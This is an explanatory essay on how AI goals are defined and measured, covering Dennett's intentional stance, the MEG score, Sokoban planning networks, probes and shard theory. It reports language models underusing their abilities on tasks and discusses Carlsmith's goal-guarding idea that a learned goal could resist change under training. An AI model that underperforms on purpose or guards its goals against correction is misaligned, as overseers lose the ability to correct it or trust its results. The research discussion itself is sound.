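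The observer's interests affect how many exceptions are acceptable. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts the misses. Brown finds a further pattern in some of those misses and predicts better, but has to work harder for each bet, and both can get rich. The choice is similar for the maze network. At a fork, someone who always predicts "cheese" is usually right, and someone who also measures the distances is right more often. An observer in a hurry might reasonably say that the network wants cheese and sometimes fails to go for it, but one who needs to know when it will fail should use the distances.

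Dennett goes further and accepts that two observers could attribute different desires to the same person and predict that person's behaviour equally well over the years, yet disagree on particular occasions, such as whether the person will order steak or lobster. If neither observer can improve by studying the other's successes, Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles which desires the person really has. In the 1981 essay he considered this problem negligible in practice for humans, whose behaviour is so varied that few interpretations fit it. The problem is more serious for a mouse in a maze, which has few ways to show what it wants.

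### Wanting an outcome and bringing it about

In the behavioural sense, a goal is an outcome that a system reliably brings about, whereas a desire attributed under the intentional stance may never be satisfied. A beginner who loses every chess game to a grandmaster still wants to win, and an observer who assumes this can predict that the beginner will take an undefended queen. Adam Shimi's essay *Focus* gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that would consistently lose to its stronger successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo still seems just as directed at winning, although Shimi adds that if a player is bad enough, it becomes debatable whether it is trying to win at all.

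Shimi suggests comparing a system's choices with those of policies that reinforcement learning would produce if it rewarded the goal, including partly trained ones. It is difficult to decide how much training to require. If untrained policies are included, any policy counts as fully directed at any goal, because training could have started from it.

False beliefs can also keep someone from achieving what they want. A passenger who always runs to platform 4 because of an outdated timetable wants to catch the train and reliably misses it. An observer who attributes both the desire and the false belief can predict that the passenger will turn round on hearing the right platform number, whereas one who looked only at outcomes might conclude that the passenger's goal was to miss trains. But an observer could save almost any attributed desire by inventing a suitable false belief. Dennett therefore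 requires an explanation of how the false belief arose, mostly from true ones, as when the passenger correctly remembers what the old timetable said. An interpretation that keeps needing new and far-fetched beliefs is probably wrong.

A ball steered by a magnet can achieve an outcome without wanting it. Chris Leong gives this example in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay that applies Dennett's ideas to AI safety. Someone under a table moves a magnet so that a metal ball above it goes round every barrier and into a hole. The ball reaches the hole from many starting points despite obstacles, so while the magnet is there it has a goal in the behavioural sense. Someone who sees only the tabletop may predict the ball best by attributing a desire to it. Leong argues that such a ball is not an agent on its own if agency requires the right internal workings.

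An observer who looks under the table can make better predictions by applying the intentional stance to the person. If someone tells the person that the hole has moved, the ball will go somewhere else. The observer can predict this change by attributing the belief and the desire to the person, but not by attributing them to the ball.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea with a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its choices better than chance.

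The hypothesis has to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of average utility that some policy could achieve, and for each level they take the policy that achieves it while acting as randomly as possible. Entropy is a measure of this randomness. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does at the goal. The score is

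MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π is the system's actual policy, m is one of these maximally random policies, and m(d | s) is the probability it gives to choice d in situation s. There are n choices available at each decision. The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the score is in units called nats.

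For a single decision, each m makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that choice), where β represents how rationally the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more often.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or its right, which are equally likely. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The calculation below is for a mouse that turns towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time.

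1. For a given β, the model predicts a turn towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. The model predicts best when this probability matches the mouse's own 0.9. This requires e^2β = 9, so β = ln 3, or about 1.10.
3. The average log-probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325.
4. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693.
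5. The difference is about 0.37 nats.

A mouse that turns at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, about 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the same steps reproduce that figure. The score can also be read as a measure of evidence. If the 90 per cent mouse makes 20 choices and 18 are towards the cheese, that record is about 1,570 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random turning. The natural logarithm of 1,570 is about 7.36, which is 20 times the score for one choice.

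A mouse that turns away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, with β = −ln 3. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be accidental, and they note that a minus sign could mark avoidance. But even with the sign, a mouse that dislikes cheese would get the same score as one that wants cheese and confuses left with right. The formula calculates utility from the actual results of the mouse's choices, so it cannot account for the false beliefs that Dennett's stance allows.

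For tasks with many steps, the algorithm starts with a guess for β. It works backwards from the last step to find the value of each choice, assuming that later choices are also partly random, and turns these values into probabilities. It then compares the real system's average utility with the model's. It raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse, until the two averages agree. For the 90 per cent mouse, the real average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model with β = 0 averages 0, so β rises to ln 3. If the researchers don't know what the system might be pursuing, the algorithm can adjust the utility function as well, but it may then miss the best function and underestimate the score.

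Researchers still have to decide what utility may depend on. If it can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, as in Shah's argument. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

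### Four objections to the measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It also criticises attempts to detect goals inside a network, but several of its examples concern measures based on behaviour.

If the maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good, including wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence, but the formula gives the opposite result. Every choice has the same expected utility, so the only policy available as a model of the mouse is the uniformly random one, which can't predict better than chance. The score is therefore 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.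 This is true, but only because every behaviour scores 0.

However, the example shows a limitation, because an indifferent mouse gets the same 0 as a hungry one that searches every corner of the empty maze. An observer using the intentional stance might say that the searching mouse wants cheese and falsely believes the maze contains some. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the goal is absent.

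Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues have a theorem that a system scores 0 for anything it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether it covers this case, since that depends on how one models the mouse's influence. Whether the theorem's wording covers the case does depend on that, but the score is still 0 if both turns have the same utility, for the same reason as before. The score could be higher for a different goal, one whose utility also depends on something the mouse can change, such as how soon it arrives.

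**How finely to specify the goal.** A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. This ambiguity is a stronger objection, because a score can't separate goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation tested. Experimenters can often change the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with another food, but they have to think of a change for which the goals predict different behaviour.

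An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that the goal an agent's policy was optimized for may not be the one that best predicts its behavior. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. The score for the official goal fell as the region grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The agent still went to the nearest squares in the region, so a search over possible goals gave a higher score to a narrower goal consisting of just those squares. Blocking them would show whether the agent would go to the others.

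Some questions about a system's exact goal may have no answer. In Dennett's example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks, "How many?" The customer had no particular number in mind, so if an observer can't find one, the observer's method is not at fault.

Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in a grid with one piece of cheese. Each mouse observes the other's decision, and both decide at the same time, so each decision depends on the other. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use do not allow this circular dependence. Methods from game theory can handle it, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

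The loop disappears if each mouse responds to the other's previous move, which is more realistic. Researchers can then hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the environment and score the other. The result applies only to that opponent, and a mouse that bluffs could score differently against a rival that sees through it. The objection therefore shows that measurement can take a lot of work and its results can be narrow, but not that there is nothing to measure.

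Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system. But any two researchers who use the same utility function and the same situations will get 0.37 for the same mouse. Similarly, in Dennett's view of desires, the observer chooses the description but not how well it predicts. MEG is objective in the sense that the result does not depend on who does the measuring, though not in the sense of being independent of any chosen model.

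### Willingness and capability in language models

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

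A weak model that does its best scores 1, and a strong model that performs no better than chance scores 0.

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. The researchers first test how accurately the model can estimate a block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it could build with that accuracy. Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 16.8, and the model's actual towers average 15.9. Its score is then (15.9 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.5.

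They tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, all of them now far behind the best systems. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each of the main tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

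The method assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks used to estimate their abilities. If a model doesn't try hard on them, the researchers will underestimate what it can do and give it too high a score. The method also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly. Low willingness to stack blocks is therefore weak evidence that a model has no goals.

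A later experiment found a pattern in a model's mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. An observer who assumes only that the model wants to reach the goal can predict most of its moves, but one who also assumes an attraction to keys can predict many of the errors too, as Brown found a pattern in what Jones treated as noise.

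### Prediction in new situations

In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah agreed with most of it but argued that the intentional stance can't support arguments about the danger of AI. People who make those arguments predict that a system will do something new after its release, perhaps something that causes human extinction, and they usually explain this by saying that the system is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" means only that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far, we still need a reason to expect its predictions to stay accurate, since none of the situations observed so far involved human extinction. Shah thought the reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system's internal mechanism, trends in experimental results, or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

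MEG cannot resolve the ambiguity that arose when Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the corner. If the cheese is always on the right during training and the two-choice mouse always turns right, it scores 0.69, the maximum, both for wanting cheese and for wanting to go right. If the experimenters then place the cheese at random, the score for cheese drops to 0 and the score for going right stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures prediction only in the situations the system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the environment. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that changes in the situation and differences between a system's picture of the world and the world itself strictly limit what observers can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

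jbkjr replied that the intentional stance need not be limited to situations already observed. We can require an attribution of beliefs and desires to predict new cases as well. To find one that does, we would want it to match the processes that actually cause the behaviour, which means making assumptions about how the system works inside and what its training favours. These assumptions explain why the predictions should hold in new situations, but they don't replace the intentional stance as an account of what "agent" means. jbkjr conceded that the stance alone is not enough to show that AI is dangerous. Shah answered, "Yeah, I agree with all of that."

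## Goals as structures inside the network

The mechanistic sense of "goal" refers to the internal workings that Shah and jbkjr appealed to. Researchers who look for goals inside a network have defined them in quite different ways, and a network can have a goal by an easy definition but not by a more demanding one.

### From internal search to diffuse machinery

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most demanding definition. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A satnav does this when it compares routes by travel time and picks the fastest. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, because it searches for weights that improve a network's score. If the resulting network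 is itself an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the training reward, as it would if the network controlling the corner-seeking mouse searched for routes to the corner.

On this definition, behaviour alone never makes something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a bottle cap's behaviour maximises some objective, but only in the trivial sense that Shah's argument describes. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative. In the 2019 paper, he and his colleagues focus on search because a system that selects its actions by one objective should push the world in one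 consistent direction. They concede in footnotes that this is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) describes a looser picture, which much writing on alignment assumes and some critics call goal realism. It divides a system into a "goal slot", which stores the system's goal, and a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains its knowledge, reasoning and skills. Changing the contents of the slot makes the same engine pursue a new goal. A system can have a slot without doing any search. A thermostat's dial is a slot, and turning it from 18 to 21 degrees makes the same switch heat the room to 21. Some systems that do search have no separate slot, because theSearch method itself depends on the goal. For example, a chess program that saves time by skipping moves that rarely lead to a win would search badly if someone changed its objective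 to losing as fast as possible.

A weaker requirement is that some structure represents an outcome and causes actions towards it, even if that structure can't be separated from the rest of the network. Some neurons in the maze network might track the position of the cheese and make moves towards it more likely, but also help to detect walls. Changing those neurons would then damage the network's navigation as well.

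At the other extreme, a network has no such structure. It might have learned hundreds of habits, such as going up where the path is open and turning right at certain kinds of junction, that together lead it to the top-right corner of most mazes. It would then have the corner as a goal in the behavioural sense but no goal in the mechanistic sense, because no part of it represents the corner.

Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" to the extent that the goal can be separated from the engine, and "messy" to the extent that it comes from a "tangled kludge" of local heuristics, impulses and desires, where final goals are hard to tell from means, beliefs or skills. Internal search with an explicit objective and the goal slot belong at the clean end, the hundreds of habits belong at the messy end, and an inseparable representation falls somewhere in between. Carlsmith admits to being unclear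 about the distinction and warns that it can mix up levels of abstraction, since even the cleanest search consists of small computations that have no goals of their own.

Carlsmith places humans between systems with a general reasoning engine that can be pointed at new goals and systems that run on local rules. Humans can work out how to do a task they have never met, which suggests they have such an engine. But someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and a bond trader relies on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Carlsmith expects AI systems to be mixed as well, because varied tasks favour explicit reasoning, while speed in a familiar setting favours local rules. This mixture does not make a system safe, since humans have it and still seek power.

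### Probes and interventions

To find out which of these descriptions fits a network, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers that its parts produce while it processes an input. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the activations. To test for a representation of the cheese, a researcher could run a network on thousands of mazes, record the activations, train a probe on most of the records to output the cheese's position, and check its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

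w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

A successful probe shows that someone can recover the information from the activations, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a fuel gauge shows how much petrol a car has, but pushing the needle up won't take the car any further. A powerful probe can also compute the information itself. If the activations contain little more than a copy of the image, the probe may learn to find the cheese in the copy. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and training a second one on the raw input for comparison.

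Activations and actions both depend on the input, so they can vary together even if neither affects the other. An intervention therefore changes the activations while keeping the input fixed. If the action then changes as predicted, the activations must have helped cause the change. Only this kind of evidence can show that a representation causes actions, as the mechanistic definition requires.

Interventions can mislead too. A large enough edit may change behaviour simply by breaking something in the network, so experimenters compare it with a random edit of the same size. An edit that doesn't change behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in several places and use an unedited copy.

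### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player cannot pull the boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives a safety reason for studying such networks: knowing how they plan and represent the objective could help researchers detect, prevent or correct goal misgeneralization.

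Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game Sokoban from reward, with no built-in model of how the game works. The network has three layers, which each run three times before every move and keep 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board. The researchers guessed that a network that plans might record two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. Linear probes given only a layer's 32 numbers for a square predicted both facts far better than probes given the raw board.

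Across the board, these predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted the player's later actions more accurately.

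To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to the same result. In 200 of them the choice concerned the player's own route, and in another 200 the route of a box. Left alone, the network takes the short way. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction to a square at the start of the long one:

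g′ = g + w_k

An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. Edits to the player's route succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer, compared with an average of 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. Edits to the box's route succeeded in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of levels in the three layers, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors. These differences show that the decoded plan is one of the causes of the network's moves.

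Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, took apart a network of the same design and could read the plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers for a square belongs to a channel, a grid of activations the size of the board. In many channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in one particular direction. The researchers call these path channels and counted 59 among the network's 96. From the weights that connect them, they worked out how the network builds a plan:

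1. It marks the first steps of possible routes next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends each route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and goes straight on more readily than it turns.
3. Obstacles contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

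When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent. They also understood the process well enough to extend it to a larger board. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

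Taufeeque and colleagues then compared how well their channels and the earlier probes could be used to make the network take a different move. The two performed similarly for box movements, with success rates of 86.3 per cent for the channels and 82.5 per cent for the probes. For the player's movements, the rates were 53.2 per cent for the channels and 20.7 per cent for the probes. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan without being part of it. Such channels help a probe to predict, but changing them has little effect on the network's moves.

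Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment, and so have shown that such systems exist. The network clearly meets the search half of the definition, since it builds, compares and discards routes. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. Targets feed positive numbers into the path channels and obstacles feed in negative ones, so the channels work a little like a score for each move. But the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, and the path channels do not record how long a route is. The network favours short routes only because they usually join box to target first. On a strict reading of "explicitly represented", it searches for solutions without representing a complete objective.

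The edits also changed the network's plan but not its goal. When Bush and colleagues' intervention succeeded, the boxes still ended up on the targets, by another route. Their results show that represented plans cause actions, but not that changing a slot could make the network push the boxes somewhere other than the targets.

### Maps and plans inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues also tried to find maps and plans inside a general-purpose system, GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that picked up useless keys. They gave it square grids written out as text, with one symbol per cell and the whole grid visible. They prompted it to reach the cell marked G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time after some written reasoning. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from completely open to maze-like.

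The model made the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Walls had a bigger effect than grid size. The model made no mistakes on open grids but chose correctly only 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But when two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Its success rate was 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without the key.

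The researchers took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and trained probes to predict what occupied each square of the grid. A linear probe was right for 39.1 per cent of squares on 11 × 11 grids. A small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns, reached 75.7 per cent. The decoded maps usually put the player and the goal near their true positions, less than two steps off on average, but spread each over several squares and missed many walls.

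Arghal and colleagues next tested whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the model's own map of it, as decoded by a probe. On average, 57.9 per cent were. They infer that a substantial share of failures come from a faulty picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is possible, but the probe also makes errors. Over all moves, the model's choices matched the decoded map 82.5 per cent of the time and the real grid about 87 per cent. On 7 × 7 grids, 86.6 per cent of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one, so the probe is the more likely source of error in those cases.

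Another probe was used to decode the model's plan by predicting its next ten moves all at once, so that it could not guess each move from the one before. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using activations from after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, but the probe still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so about once in a thousand tries, but anyone who knew that paths often run straight would also beat that rate. Larger probes did not consistently outperform smaller ones, which is evidence against the possibility that the probe was solving the maze itself.

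The map's accuracy also fell during reasoning, from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move. The probe results can't rule out that the spatial information instead moves to a form or place the probes don't detect.

Arghal and colleagues moved the player or the goal in a grid so that a different move became correct, then copied activations from the model's run on one version into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers did change it, but only at the grid symbols or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid symbols comes close to showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't show where a map or a goal is located. The researchers say that simple edits of this kind do not reliably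 alter behaviour, and they leave causal links as "an open challenge".

A partly overlapping team took up that challenge in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They put the same model in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door, interrupted its reasoning at many points, and forced it to choose a move. The probability it gave to the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preference typically settled about halfway through, well before it stated a decision in words.

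A probe could predict how firmly the model had decided from its activations over roughly the last dozen units of text. But when Okcu and colleagues pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as for a random push. Replacing the activations entirely with those from another decision produced the intended switch in 20.8 per cent. The probe and the edits are not fully comparable, because the probe measured how firmly the model had decided, while the edits were meant to change which move it chose.

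Editing the written reasoning had far more effect. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. If the model's eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, the model always switched, and even at 0.95 or above it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6 per cent. Editing activations may have had less effect because it changed only the last few, leaving the model with all its earlier reasoning to draw on. The failed edits show that a good probe can give little guidance on how to control a model, though Okcu and colleagues note that they do not show that the model ignores the information.

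The model may also fail to act on information that it can report. In three cases the team examined, it chose a move that was blocked by a wall, even though it correctly said the move was blocked when asked separately.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objection to probes

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, mainly because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, and even one system may contain several procedures for it. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

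Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment tests a classifier that compares weights across networks, which the Sokoban researchers never needed. That comparison is hard even if each network represents its goal clearly, because two networks can do the same job with very different weights, for example when the same neurons appear in a different order. Bush and colleagues' probes read activations inside a single network, where the same numbers can keep the same meaning from one Sokoban level to the next. The Sokoban results also depend on interventions, and Rajcic and Søgaard made none. Their argument does count against a goal detector that would work on any network without new training. But networks may vary less than this suggests, since Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channel and route-building weights in four more networks that they trained separately.

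A second argument is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse can learn to find cheese by tracking only yellow things. Where everything yellow is cheese, the mouse reliably gets cheese, but the structure that guides it represents yellow things, not cheese. This is a good reason to distinguish the senses of "goal". An experimenter can expose the difference with a yellow block, as Langosco and colleagues did with the yellow gem.

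Rajcic and Søgaard's last point is harder to answer. They cite research on mice whose brains appear to track progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of its end. If a network works the same way, someone searching it for a represented outcome would not find one. Probes and interventions can show that a goal representation exists, but when they find nothing, the network may have none or the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing.

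### Rewriting a goal

If a network had a goal slot, anyone who found it could rewrite the goal. The network would then apply its existing knowledge and skills to the new goal, much as a thermostat works toward a new temperature when someone turns the dial. This would be the most convenient way to repair a misaligned system, but it would also mean that a small change during training could make a harmless system dangerous without reducing its skills.

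A slot would also affect what further training does. *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another part of Carlsmith's report, examines the idea that a goal eventually crystallises. Once the slot holds the goal that earns the most reward, any change to that goal would lower the reward, so training would improve only the engine. Carlsmith observes that this argument makes most sense if the slot and the engine are quite separable.

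In diffuse machinery, no single part holds the goal, so nobody could change the goal by rewriting one part. Training would have to alter many heuristics, tastes and habits of attention, and a new aim would not automatically come with the skills to serve it. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants the wages to give to animal charities, and Fred loves the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, because compassion would distract him and make him hesitate. A system with diffuse machinery may still change a great deal under training. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. But developers would have less control over what else changed.

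Real networks may allow something in between. Mini and colleagues could redirect the maze network by editing its activity, and Bush and colleagues could use edits to choose a route for the Sokoban player, but neither kind of edit replaces a goal throughout a system.

A language model with a prompt has something close to a goal slot outside the network. GPT-OSS-20B usually headed for the G wherever Arghal and colleagues put it. The prompt does not specify the model's tendency to move towards useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from an association, learned in training, between keys and progress in games. An instruction to ignore keys might outweigh the tendency without removing it. Further training on grids with useless keys might remove it, even if the developers did not know where in the network it came from. But they would first have to notice the problem,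 and then check that the model had not merely learned to ignore keys in grids.

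## What the word "shard" refers to

A shard theorist might call GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys a shard. Whether that is right depends on what they mean by the word. Shard theorists use it for a computation that past rewards have strengthened, for an influence on decisions across a range of situations, and for a party that bargains with other parties inside the same mind. Evidence for a shard in one of these senses may be very weak evidence for a shard in the others.

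### A computation that reward strengthened

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby who learns to drink juice. By luck, some juice reaches the baby's mouth. The taste of sugar sets off the baby's innate reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the computations that led to the taste. When the baby next sees a juice pouch in similar circumstances, those computations are more likely to run, and the baby reaches for it. Pope and Turner call these strengthened computations a juice shard.

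David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview, gives a similar example with a lollipop and suggests how the brain might determine which computations to strengthen. The inborn circuitry is too simple to recognise a lollipop, so it might just reinforce every computation that started in the last 30 seconds. In the juice example, this rule would strengthen both the reaching and the crying that made a parent bring the pouch closer. Crying brings the pouch into view and seeing it triggers reaching, so the two become links in a chain. Udell calls these links subshards and thinks a typical shard contains many.

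Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, pictures the result as a tree. The trunk is the action that leads directly to the reward, such as sucking on the straw. The branches are actions that lead to a situation closer to the trunk, such as grabbing the pouch or crying for it. All the actions on one tree belong to the same shard.

None of this requires the baby to think about juice. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards as cached behaviours, which are responses that a system stores because they worked before and reuses without working out again what would be best. The essay also raises the question of why behaviour should split into separate shards. Training that strengthens successful responses could instead leave one tangled mass with no natural divisions.

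### An influence on decisions

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner (2022) defines values as influences on decisions, "also known as shards". On this definition, a baby values juice if, in a range of contexts, something in the baby's decision-making favours actions and plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner had earlier used "shard" more broadly than "value", because few people would list doughnuts among their values.

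Turner's example is a person who values candy. One subshard makes the person grab candy that is in the centre of their view. Another makes candy a subgoal in the planning system if the person is hungry and low on sugar and the plan could include candy. A third makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while hungry. Turner imagines a few thousand of these subshards. Someone could delete many of them, or change how hungry the person must be before one applies, and the person would still value candy. But if someone replaced the concept of candy with that of a flower in all of them, the person would start eating flowers when hungry. By the same reasoning, a baby who stopped responding to red pouches would still have a juice shard if enough other subshards kept steering the baby towards juice.

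A learned habit of salivating at the word "juice" is a computation that reward strengthened, but on its own it doesn't favour plans that lead to juice. Turner's definition of a shard also requires the computation to influence decisions towards an outcome. This makes a shard similar to a goal in the mechanistic sense, although its parts may be spread across the network. Turner adds that it is a category mistake to talk of "maximising" such a value. A shard influences decisions, but it need not contain a score for an agent to maximise.

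### A party that bids and negotiates

Pope and Turner also write that the juice shard bids for plans that involve drinking juice. This sounds like an auction, but the simplest version needs only addition. As Lang describes it, each active shard contributes a number to each possible action, and the network turns the totals into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(S(a)) / Σ exp(S(b)), where S(a) = s₁(a) + s₂(a) + …

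Here sᵢ(a) is what shard i contributes to action a, and the sum in the denominator covers every available action b. Suppose the baby can reach for a pouch or turn to an adult. The juice shard contributes 2 to reaching, and a shard concerned with company contributes 1 to turning. The probability of reaching is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. If someone covers the pouch with a cloth and the juice shard contributes nothing, the probability falls to about 0.27. The baby will seem torn between the two, although its shards have not bargained with each other.

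Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC), who published a critical summary of shard theory in December 2022, describes a version with a planner. The juice shard might bring up a memory of juice when doing so has previously led the planner to choose juice. It does not search for new ways to get juice. If no such memory has ever influenced the planner, the shard is no more likely to bring one up than to do anything else.

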